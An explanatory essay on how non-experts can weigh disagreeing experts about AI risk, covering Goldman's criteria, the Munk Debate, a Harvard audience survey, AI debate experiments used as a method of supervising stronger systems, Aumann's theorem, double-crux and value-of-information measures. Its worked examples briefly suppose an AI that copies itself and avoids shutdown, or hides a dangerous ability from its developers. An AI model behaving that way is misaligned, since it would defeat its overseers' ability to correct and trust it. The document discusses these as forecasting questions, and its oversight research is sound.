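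Suppose that 80% of experts who are right sound fluent, and so do 70% of those who are wrong. If a listener thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, hearing an expert defend it fluently should raise that chance only to 53%. The gap between the shares of right and wrong experts who sound fluent is probably even smaller among speakers whom a podcast or debate series chose partly because they speak well.

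### Counting experts who share their sources

When arguments don't help, it seems natural to ask what most experts think. Goldman uses probability theory to show when an additional expert should count. Let H be a claim that experts X and Y both believe. The strength of their joint testimony is

P(both believe H | H true) / P(both believe H | H false) = R_X × R_Y

where

R_X = P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)

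R_Y = P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)

If Y blindly follows X, Y will agree whether or not X is right, so R_Y is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. The same is true if Y adopts only 40% of X's opinions but is no more likely to adopt the true ones than the false ones.

Suppose five experts believe a claim, and each one's belief alone would double the odds that it is true. If they reached their views independently, the odds rise 32-fold, and a claim that started at 50% becomes 97% likely. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds only double, and the claim becomes 67% likely.

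AI forecasters fall somewhere between these cases. Many who expect AGI soon extrapolate from METR's time horizons, so they will all be wrong if METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work. Many who expect slow change compare AI to electricity, and they will all be wrong if AI spreads differently. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatures show that many informed people hold this view, but not how many reached it independently.

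Goldman accepts that the number of experts on each side sometimes matters. If one expert listens to another's reasons, looks for flaws the other missed and still agrees, that agreement is evidence. He also thinks that a novice may be right to side with the majority when it includes nearly all experts. There is no such majority on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't always true. A follower's opinion can be informative. Suppose that two teachers disagree, and that a student who has listened to both has a 70% chance of choosing the one who is right. If she then copies everything that teacher says, she adds no new research, but her choice still favours his views by 7 to 3.

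Goldman's formula can accommodate this student, since her R_Y is 7/3, not 1. The dispute is then mainly about which kind of follower a novice should expect. The number of AI safety researchers is some evidence for their view if they joined the field after weighing both sides, but much weaker evidence if most of them joined through friends who were already worried. I expect some of both, but an outsider can't easily find out the proportions.

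### Credentials without an agreed examiner

A medical degree shows that other doctors have tested its holder's knowledge. Goldman therefore treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts. Credentials help most where experts agree on their field's basic facts and methods, so they are less useful for judging AGI forecasts, which have no agreed method.

A novice who trusts winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, would find them on both sides. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* notes that Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on machine learning. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement about extinction, while LeCun has argued publicly that AI poses no existential threat. The award was for research on neural networks, and being good at designing them doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting how governments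 and companies will use them.

Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, but they earned it on other subjects and over shorter periods. To decide whether that record matters more than an AI researcher's Turing Award, a non-expert would need another expert's advice on whose expertise is more relevant, a question on which people also disagree.

### Interests on every side

Financial interests are easier for a novice to investigate. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If only one of two experts has such an interest, Goldman thinks the novice should trust the other more.

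A non-expert will struggle to find an AI expert with no stake in the answer. Company leaders raise money by promising powerful systems. Safety researchers often depend on donors who already think the danger is serious, and the researchers may have built their careers on that belief. Academics whose methods have gone out of fashion have a reason to hope that current methods will fail. People who write books and newsletters for either side may lose readers if they change their minds.

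It can even be hard to tell whether a claim serves the speaker's interest. When the head of an AI company warns that its products could be catastrophic, he may frighten customers and invite regulation, which makes the warning look sincere. But he may also impress investors with how powerful the products are, or encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Listeners will give the warning too much weight if they are sure it goes against the speaker's interest, or too little if they are sure it is marketing.

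Biases that a whole field shares are even harder for a novice to deal with. Goldman warns that researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and the novice can't discover this by asking others in the same field. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. He also cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements.

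In the tournament, experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public on questions that resolved within a few years. This suggests that, at least for such questions, the councillor has good reason to listen to them rather than guess for herself, even though she can't decide between them.

### Track records that stop short of the question

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130. Ordinary people can't judge the prediction now, but anyone there on that day can see whether it comes true. If someone repeatedly makes predictions like this and they come true, a novice can conclude that the person has special knowledge without knowing what it consists of. Success is even stronger evidence when a question has thousands of possible answers,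 because a lucky guess is then unlikely.

A track record is much less useful for judging forecasts about AI risk than for judging forecasts of eclipses. Astronomers predict the 2130 eclipse with the same method that produced hundreds of predictions people have already checked. Someone who has predicted AI benchmark results well hasn't shown in the same way that they can predict AI takeover. In the largest tournament on these questions, forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risk by 2100.

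Goldman suggests that once a novice has identified a few experts by their records, she can extend some trust to the people they train or recommend. On the pace of AI progress, she might reasonably trust a forecaster with a good record on benchmarks to recommend others who are good at the same thing. But if she trusts a colleague's estimate of extinction risk because the forecaster recommends it, she is relying on a skill that neither the forecaster nor the colleague has demonstrated.

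### Whether novices can do better

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. She argues that laypeople can often tell whether an expert is honest and responsible, for example by noticing whether he keeps repeating a claim without responding to criticism of it. A Reuters Institute paper on journalism (2026) includes her criteria in a chapter about whom to trust.

Her approach is practical because the novice doesn't have to settle the scientific question first. The councillor could check whether a forecaster publishes dated predictions and admits mistakes. The AI Futures Project has done both, and Cotra wrote about having underestimated AI's abilities. These tests should help the councillor ignore people who have never said anything that could turn out wrong. They are less helpful for choosing between careful people, who are on both sides of the AI debate.

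A sceptic can also object that applying the tests properly takes some expertise. A reader has to understand the difference between an 80% and a 50% time horizon to know whether Naam has answered a criticism or changed the subject. This seems right for the hardest exchanges, but the tests are still useful. Someone with no scientific training can see that a person predicted AGI by 2025 and now denies having said so.

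The novice's task may also be broader than picking a winner. Another philosophy paper titled *Experts* describes a "novice-oriented" account, on which an expert is someone who can help laypeople with their thinking. By that standard, two experts who disagree could both help the councillor. If they explain that their dates differ because one expects firms to adopt AI within two years and the other expects it to take twenty, she may know enough about local employers to have a view. She could also choose a training scheme that would be worth its cost under either forecast.

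### The 2023 Munk Debate

The Munk Debates, a series held in Toronto, ask audiences to vote before and after each event. On 22 June 2023 the motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023).

In the opening vote, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a swing of three percentage points to the opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, which implies a closing vote of 64% to 36%. The organisers declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners because the side that gains votes wins, even though nearly two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

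The closing figure is uncertain. Global Nerdy reports a swing of four points, and a screen in the hall apparently showed 61% to 39%. The voting system seems to have failed at the end, and the organisers then asked for votes by email, so the people who voted afterwards may differ from those who voted at the start.

Nor does a small swing mean that few people changed their minds. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had done so, but

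swing = share who joined a side − share who left it

If 20% of the audience had moved from supporting the motion to opposing it and 17% had moved the other way, the swing would also have been three points. The larger side also has more voters to lose. If 9% of each side had changed their vote for reasons unrelated to the arguments, the motion would have lost six points and gained three, and the net loss of three points would have matched the swing the organisers reported.

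Even a perfect count would measure persuasion and not accuracy. To measure accuracy, we need to know what is true. One common way to score a probability p is

score = (p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a listener's estimate moves from 50% to 70%. If the event happens, her score improves from 0.25 to 0.09. If it doesn't, her score worsens from 0.25 to 0.49. Her change of mind looks the same in both cases, and nobody yet knows the outcome for AI. In 2013 a Munk audience swung 28 points towards the motion that men are obsolete, which presumably tells us more about the speakers than about men.

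The wording of the motion makes the AI vote even harder to interpret. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2% could reasonably vote for the motion, because that is still a threat, or against it, because extinction is very unlikely. The two opponents of the motion also reached the same conclusion for different reasons, which a listener who only counted the experts on each side would have missed. LeCun thought that people would build superhuman AI and keep it under control, while Mitchell doubted that it was coming any time soon.

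### A 2026 event at Harvard

A smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), measured probabilities instead of votes. It surveyed people who attended a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

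About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed surveys both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, and the average rose from about 51% to 57%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

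| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The 20% of experts who moved down were two people out of ten. If each of the two had been equally likely to move up or down, there would have been a 25% chance that both moved down, so this is very weak evidence that the event made experts less worried. None of the ten moved up, which is a little more informative. If experts had been as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal, there would have been about an 8% chance of seeing no upward moves. Attendees rated their own expertise, and they did so only after the event.

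People who already know the arguments should change their estimates less on hearing them again, whether or not the arguments are good. Newcomers may have changed theirs more because they learned something true, or because they couldn't see what was wrong with what they heard. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. Kestin and Soares think the link between changed estimates and greater confidence suggests genuine updating, but a persuasive speaker who was wrong could have the same effect.

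The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people might have given different answers because they were asked twice, and others may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the event was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The survey took its wording from the question those researchers answered, but they were not asked to assume unimpeded development.

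A better study would take the people who signed up and randomly assign each of them to a talk by Soares, a talk by an equally good sceptic, or a talk about something else. If newcomers moved 12 points towards the view of whichever AI speaker they heard, we would learn that they are easy to persuade, but not which speaker had made them more accurate.

### Debates with known answers

To test whether debate leads people to the truth, researchers have to use questions whose answers they already know. Most experiments of this kind come from AI safety research. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves by having two such systems argue before a human judge. The judge in these experiments is much like Goldman's novice.

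Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser whom they assign to argue for one of two answers, so the adviser is wrong about half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites early experiments, from 2022, in which short debates did not make judges more accurate at answering questions about a text.

Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after hearing one human adviser. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. When AI systems argued instead, debate had no advantage, at least partly because the systems of 2023 were bad at defending wrong answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads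 to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of sessions with one adviser.

| Study | Who argued | Right after a debate | Right after one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI systems | 78% | 80% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | AI systems | 88% | 78% |
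| Rahman and colleagues | AI systems | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI systems | 58% | 49% |

The last two studies are closer to the dispute about AI, because the judges often began with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less of the virus than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides using scientific sources, and the judges could question them between rounds.

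Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while hearing one adviser left it roughly unchanged (61% before, 60% after). Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. The two methods differed most for mainstream judges, who ended up 15 points more accurate after a debate than after one adviser. About half of that gap came from the single adviser making them less accurate. Sceptics gained five points from a single adviser, and for them the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

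The average for one adviser hides two very different results. By combining the figures that Rahman and colleagues give for different kinds of session, one can work out that judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and only 37% when he argued against it. An honest adviser was therefore better than a debate, and a dishonest one much worse. If h is the share of advisers who argue for the truth, the two methods give equal accuracy when

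84h + 37(1 − h) = 70

which makes h about 0.7. On these figures, someone who could find an adviser who was right more than 70% of the time would do better to listen to that adviser alone. Debate is more valuable to people who can't tell which advisers are reliable, and they are the people Goldman was writing about.

Debate also helped judges to know when they might be wrong. The researchers scored the judges' stated confidence in much the same way as the probabilities above. The average score was 0.23 after debates and 0.34 after one adviser. (Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.) But of the judges who started out confident in a wrong answer, only a third changed to the right one after a debate, compared with 42% after one adviser, although that difference could easily be chance.

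### A harder test in 2026

Carro and colleagues made the test harder by giving the debaters no special access to the answers. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in turns of up to 100 words, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each human judge read only one debate.

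Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debates and fell slightly, from 51% to 49%, after advice from one adviser. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of its improvement may have come from people abandoning a false belief and then guessing. The final scores, which differ by nine points, are a fairer comparison. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 judges and the other had about 80. With so few people, both the nine-point difference and the difference between 58% and guessing could be due to chance.

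Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges who had read a debate would do better on a different question about the same subject. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the change was far from statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit transfers, although they describe it as doing so. This matters for public debates because organisers hope that listeners will leave with a better understanding of AI in general, not just of the one motion.

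Combining several human judges' decisions by weighted voting raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, the best result for people in the study.

Asking an AI system would have produced the right answer even more often. GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time before reading a debate and 90% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 started at a similar level and fell to 79%, though this may have been due to chance. But a novice who asks an AI system when AGI will arrive mostly gets another opinion, and she can't separate its sources from the experts' own.

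### Why the results may not apply to AI forecasts

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose questions with known answers and paired a true answer with a false one, so one side was always right. But when one expert gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, both may be wrong. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, that will favour the first expert but won't show that 10% was the right figure.

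In the 2023 and 2024 studies, debaters could also quote from the source text. Quotations help a novice because they let her check part of an esoteric dispute for herself. But some of the judges' mistakes in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* were on questions whose answers were hard to demonstrate with quotations or were only implied by the text. Nearly all disputes about AI risk are like this. Experts can quote METR's measurements, but those don't show whether a system more capable than its makers would obey them.

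Debate's advantage seems to depend on the debaters knowing something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which debate didn't consistently help AI judges when the debaters had no extra information, and a 2026 study which found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two experts can tell the councillor things she doesn't know about today's AI systems, but if neither of them knows when AGI will arrive, she can't learn it from their debate.

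Real experts also usually believe what they say. In the experiments, one side had to defend an answer that the researchers knew was false, and judges could sometimes notice that side struggling. An expert who sincerely holds a mistaken view has no need to invent evidence or avoid questions, so a novice may find the mistake harder to detect than a false answer that someone was assigned to defend.

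Researchers could test non-experts on disputes where the experts themselves don't know the answer by using AI questions that will resolve within a few months. For example, experts could debate whether METR will report a time horizon above 100 hours by a certain date, and non-experts could give a probability before and after the debate. One comparison group could read a statement from a single expert, and another could see only the average forecast of a panel. Scoring the forecasts after the questions resolve would show whether hearing the debate had made people more accurate, which neither the Munk vote nor the Harvard survey can show. The experiment would still not cover extinction risk.

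## The theory of disagreement and how a crux is measured

The experts can check each other's reasoning, unlike the councillor, who had to decide whom to trust. Many have been reading each other's arguments for years. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people who know each other's estimates must have the same estimate.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

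*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) lists the conditions for Aumann's agreement theorem. Both people must reason by Bayes' rule and start from the same prior (the probability they assign before seeing any evidence). Their current estimates and their rationality must also be common knowledge, which means that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The two people don't need to have seen the same evidence.

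Suppose Mia and Leo both start with a 20% probability that a new AI system is dangerous, and each runs a separate, independent test. A dangerous system is four times as likely as a safe one to give a warning sign, and half as likely to give a clean result. Mia sees a warning sign and goes up to 50%. Leo gets a clean result and goes down to 11%. If they tell each other only these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both arrive at the same odds:

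1/4 × 4 × 1/2 = 1/2, or a probability of 33%

If both had seen warning signs, both would have said 50%, and on hearing each other's estimate both should have gone up to 80%. The theorem works because an honest estimate from a rational person is itself evidence, so it doesn't imply that people should split the difference.

The proof is short. Let M be everything that is common knowledge between them, and let k stand for each thing that Mia might privately know, given M. Her estimate q is common knowledge, so it must be q for every possible k. Averaging over the possibilities gives

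P(U | M) = Σ P(k | M) × P(U | k) = Σ P(k | M) × q = q

where U is the event in dispute. The same argument shows that Leo's estimate also equals P(U | M). Since they share a prior, P(U | M) is a single number, so their estimates are equal.

AI experts don't fully meet any of the theorem's conditions. Bostrom and colleagues single out the identical prior as problematic, and it is probably the least realistic condition here. Someone who starts from the slow spread of electricity and someone who starts from a causal model of automated research had different expectations before either saw METR's data, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

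Common knowledge fails in less obvious ways. Kokotajlo and Narayanan know each other's published views, but a quoted median may be months old, two people's "p(doom)" may cover different events, and each may suspect the other of choosing numbers for an audience. Secret evidence would matter less if everyone were rational and honest, because an Anthropic employee's estimate would then reflect what the employee had seen, even if the company redacted the evidence itself.

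Experts also don't reason as perfect Bayesians. In the AI Impacts surveys, wording the question differently moved the forecast date for nearly the same milestone by 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. Karger and colleagues say that if participants in the 2022 tournament were methodical Bayesians, it would be puzzling that neither side persuaded the other.

### Whether lasting disagreement is honest

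The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argued in a 2004 paper that most lasting disagreements are dishonest, by which they meant that people break standards they themselves endorse. People can do this through self-deception, without lying. Someone who keeps his view after learning that an equally informed person rejects it seems to assume that he reasons better than the other person. He rarely has good evidence for this, and he would criticise anyone else who assumed it without evidence.

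AI experts often explain their opponents' views this way. Some safety researchers say that sceptics haven't read the arguments, and some sceptics say that safety researchers talk only to one another. Both explanations may be partly true. But a researcher who offers one should ask how an opponent would explain her own views, and whether she would accept that kind of explanation as a reason to be less confident in them.

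The charge is less convincing when someone has independent evidence of being more reliable. Domain experts did better than superforecasters on the four AI results that came in by mid-2025, so they have some reason to trust themselves more on the pace of progress. It is also unclear whether people should have to justify their priors. A forecaster who gives great weight to historical base rates and an opponent who gives them little may both be unable to say why. Cowen and Hanson could answer that a forecaster should be less sure of her prior if attending a different university would have given her the opposite one.

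### Whether to move towards an equal

Philosophers ask how much you should change your mind when you disagree with an "epistemic peer", someone who is as well informed as you and as good at reasoning about the subject. In David Christensen's example, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, each should apparently become much less confident, since either could have made the mistake. Adam Elga defends a more general principle, the equal weight view, that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own.

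The rule that two peers who disagree should meet in the middle is harder to apply to AI risk than it sounds, because the middle depends on the scale, which the rule doesn't specify. If one forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% probability and the other gives it 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds, which treats a doubling of the odds as equally important at any level, gives a probability of about 1.6%.

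Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view neglects the original evidence. If one peer assessed that evidence correctly and the other made a mistake, the first has less reason to change their view. This is plausible, but it gives little guidance to two people who each believe they assessed the evidence correctly.

Elga limits his view in complicated disputes like the one over AI, where people who disagree about the conclusion usually disagree about many related questions too. The concerned forecaster may think the skeptic is wrong about how AI systems acquire goals, how fast they will improve, and how well governments will respond. Even setting aside their disagreement about the conclusion, she expects him to be less reliable on this subject, so she doesn't consider him a peer and needn't give his opinion equal weight. But he can use the same reasoning to discount hers.

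Each group therefore needs a way to judge the other that doesn't depend on the dispute. The tournament provides one, since experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the questions that had resolved. This gives both groups only a modest reason to revise their views, because the record covers short-range questions.

### The double-crux procedure

Two people who move towards each other's estimates may become more accurate, but they won't find out why they disagreed. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit in California that teaches reasoning skills, developed a procedure for finding out. The two people look for a double crux, which is a question to which they expect opposite answers, and where either of them would change their mind about the original dispute if their expected answer turned out to be wrong.

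Suppose Nora says that AI will take over AI research by 2030 and Omar says it won't happen before 2040. They first agree on what "take over" means, since their disagreement may only be about words. They decide it means that a leading AI company could dismiss its human researchers and keep making progress at the same pace.

Each then looks for cruxes separately by asking, "What would I have to learn to change my mind?" Nora writes that she would give a much later date if AI systems couldn't manage projects lasting several months. Omar writes that he would give a much earlier one if a shortage of computing power turned out not to limit research. These are different questions, so they look together for one that matters to both. They try asking whether a company's progress would at least double if it kept its computing power fixed and added a million AI researchers. Nora thinks it would and Omar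 thinks it wouldn't.

Next, each imagines learning that the other is right. Omar finds that he really would move to about 2030. Nora realises that she would move only to 2032, because she expects computing power to grow quickly anyway. The question is a crux for Omar but not for her, so they have to keep looking. If they find a question that is a crux for both, they can look for evidence about it or repeat the procedure with that question as the dispute.

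This step is useful because people often defend a belief with reasons that aren't what convinced them. If Nora had merely argued with Omar about computing power, she could have lost the argument and kept her forecast almost unchanged.

The main objection to the procedure is that many beliefs rest on numerous weak reasons. Suppose a skeptic starts at even odds on a catastrophe and has eight independent reasons for doubt, each of which halves the odds. Her probability is

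(1/2)⁸ = 1/256 in odds, or about 0.4%

which is close to the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction from AI. If an opponent demolishes one of her reasons, she goes up to 0.8%. The opponent would have to demolish five of the eight to bring her to 11%. She has no single crux, and she isn't being stubborn.

Step-by-step arguments such as Carlsmith's make this problem lopsided. Someone who gives each of six premises 90% has six cruxes, because the argument fails if any premise is false. But someone who gives each premise 50% may have none, because becoming certain that one premise was true would raise her probability for the conclusion only from 1.6% to 3.1%.

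One could reply that weak reasons often have a common source. All eight of the skeptic's reasons might come from a general distrust of long theoretical arguments, and that distrust could then be her crux. But it is hard to settle with evidence by 2030 whether the distrust is justified. A more practical response is to measure how much each question matters, instead of classifying each one as a crux or not.

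### Value of information

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, propose two such measures. They developed them for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration between people with high and low estimates of AI risk. The first, value of information (VOI), applies to one forecaster. If U is the event that ultimately matters, c means that the answer to the crux question is yes, and ¬c means that it is no, then

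VOI = P(c) × KL[P(U|c) ‖ P(U)] + P(¬c) × KL[P(U|¬c) ‖ P(U)]

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For a yes-or-no event it is

KL[p ‖ q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

with logarithms to base 10. VOI can also be read as an expected gain in accuracy. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, and VOI is how much she expects learning the answer to improve that score.

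In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks it 35% likely that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will go up to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will go down to 15.7%. The KL terms are 0.0080 for a yes and 0.0027 for a no, so

VOI = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

This number is hard to interpret by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the highest VOI possible for Alice. If she learned for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, the VOI would be 0.217. The VOI of the question about copying and shutdown is 2.1% of that, so she expects the answer to remove about 2% of her uncertainty.

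The formula weights each change of mind by its probability. Many people use "crux" for any event that would alarm them, however unlikely, but Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". If Alice gave an event a 0.1% chance of happening, and it would raise her forecast to 90%, its VOI would be 0.0005, about a ninth of that of her more ordinary question. Red flags are worth watching for, but someone who waits for one will probably learn nothing.

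A question can have a high VOI even if the event it asks about would neither cause nor prevent a catastrophe. Most participants in the 2023 study seem to have considered everything they could infer from a yes. For example, a forecaster might become more worried if the United States passed strict AI laws, even if she thought the laws would help, because something frightening had probably happened first.

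### Why a forecaster's own expected shift is zero

Alice can expect to change her mind, but she can't expect to change it in a particular direction. Her current estimate has to be the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(¬c) × P(U|¬c)

In her case, 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. If the average came to 25%, she would already have a reason to say 25%.

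One skeptic in the 2023 study put the chance of AI catastrophe at one in 100 million, then said on a call that there was about a 50% chance of changing that forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic realised that this meant the forecast was too low and raised it tenfold.

The same rule limits how much someone with a very low estimate can expect to move. A forecaster at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance that her estimate will be 1% or higher after 2030, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for her entire 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also used the rule to save time, asking participants only for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c) and calculating P(U|¬c) from those.

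VOI can still be large when the expected shift is zero. Upward and downward moves cancel in the average, but the KL terms are never negative, so both kinds of move add to VOI.

### Value of discrimination

The second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), applies to two people, A and B. It starts with how much they disagree now:

D(U) = KL[P_A(U) ‖ P_B(U)] + KL[P_B(U) ‖ P_A(U)]

The first term is what B would gain in log score by adopting A's view if A is right, and the second is what A would gain by adopting B's if B is right. VOD is the amount by which the answer to the crux question should reduce that disagreement:

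VOD = D(U) − w × D(U|c) − (1 − w) × D(U|¬c)

A and B usually give different odds of a yes on c, so Rosenberg and colleagues set the weight w by taking the geometric mean of those odds and converting it to a probability. A positive VOD indicates a convergent crux, which should bring the two people closer together, and a negative VOD indicates a divergent crux.

They illustrate this with Alice, who is 99% sure that AGI is coming and gives doom a 60% probability, and Bob, who gives both 1%. Both would put doom at 60% if they learned that AGI was coming, so that answer would end their disagreement. Learning that it wasn't coming would leave Alice at 60% and lower Bob to 0.4%, increasing D from 1.28 to about 1.53. The compromise probability of AGI is 50%, so VOD is 0.52, or 40% of their original disagreement.

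For a yes-or-no event, D simplifies to the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the logarithm of their odds ratio. It therefore combines two measures of disagreement, which can differ on which of two disagreements is larger.

### One question, several verdicts

Suppose a concerned forecaster and a skeptic each estimate the chance that, by 2030, an AI system will have hidden a dangerous ability from its developers for six months. The concerned forecaster says 30% and the skeptic says 2%. The table shows what each would then think about an AI catastrophe.

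| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 | 250 | 0.48 |
| If the answer is yes | 40% | 2% | 38 | 33 | 0.58 |
| If the answer is no | 11.4% | 0.06% | 11.4 | 211 | 0.26 |

If the answer is yes, their disagreement nearly doubles in percentage points but mostly disappears when measured in odds, because the skeptic's estimate rises twentyfold while the concerned forecaster's only doubles. If the answer is no, they move closer on both scales, so they converge in odds either way.

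The expected gap in percentage points also depends on whose forecast of the crux we use. By the concerned forecaster's probabilities it is

0.30 × 38 + 0.70 × 11.37 ≈ 19.4 points

and by the skeptic's it is

0.02 × 38 + 0.98 × 11.37 ≈ 11.9 points

(The 11.37 comes from the unrounded estimates.) The question closes about 3% of the gap on the first calculation and 40% on the second. Each forecaster expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, so any narrowing they expect has to come from a change in the other's estimate. The concerned forecaster expects the skeptic's estimate to rise from 0.1% to about 0.6%, while the skeptic expects the concerned forecaster's estimate to fall from 20% to 12%.

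VOD uses the compromise probability, here 8.6%:

VOD = 0.48 − 0.086 × 0.58 − 0.914 × 0.26 ≈ 0.19

which is 39% of their initial disagreement. That looks impressive, but the figure depends on a probability of the crux that neither of them believes.

The VOI is 0.022 for the concerned forecaster and 0.0004 for the skeptic, a 55-fold difference. As shares of the most each could learn, the two values are similar, at about 10% and 11%. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate how much one side expects the other to learn, by putting the first side's probability of the crux into the second side's formula. The concerned forecaster expects the skeptic to learn about 14 times as much as the skeptic expects to. They suggest that large differences of this kind are opportunities for a bet.

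The best scale depends on the purpose. The $10 billion safety rule discussed earlier is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. The concerned forecaster would support it now, and the skeptic would oppose it. If the question resolved yes, both would support it, even though the gap between their forecasts would widen to 38 percentage points. That wider gap would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the question could settle the policy dispute.

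### Why one question is unlikely to close a large gap

Suppose we want a question that would make these two agree completely, whatever the answer. Both would have to give the same probability x after a yes and the same lower probability y after a no. The skeptic's current 0.1% is the average of x and y, so y can't be above 0.1%, and

P_skeptic(c) × x ≤ 0.1%

Almost all of the concerned forecaster's 20% must then come from the case where the answer is yes:

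P_concerned(c) × x ≥ 19.9%

Dividing the second line by the first shows that the concerned forecaster must think a yes is at least 199 times as likely as the skeptic does. If she gives a yes a 30% chance, he can give it at most about 0.15%, and both must put the chance of catastrophe after a yes at 66% or higher.

A perfect crux has to be a question on which two people disagree about as much as they do on the original question. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a nearly perfect crux, one person gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and explosive economic growth by 2030 a 1% chance. The other gives them 40% and 44%. Both would put the chance of extinction at 90% if the growth happened.

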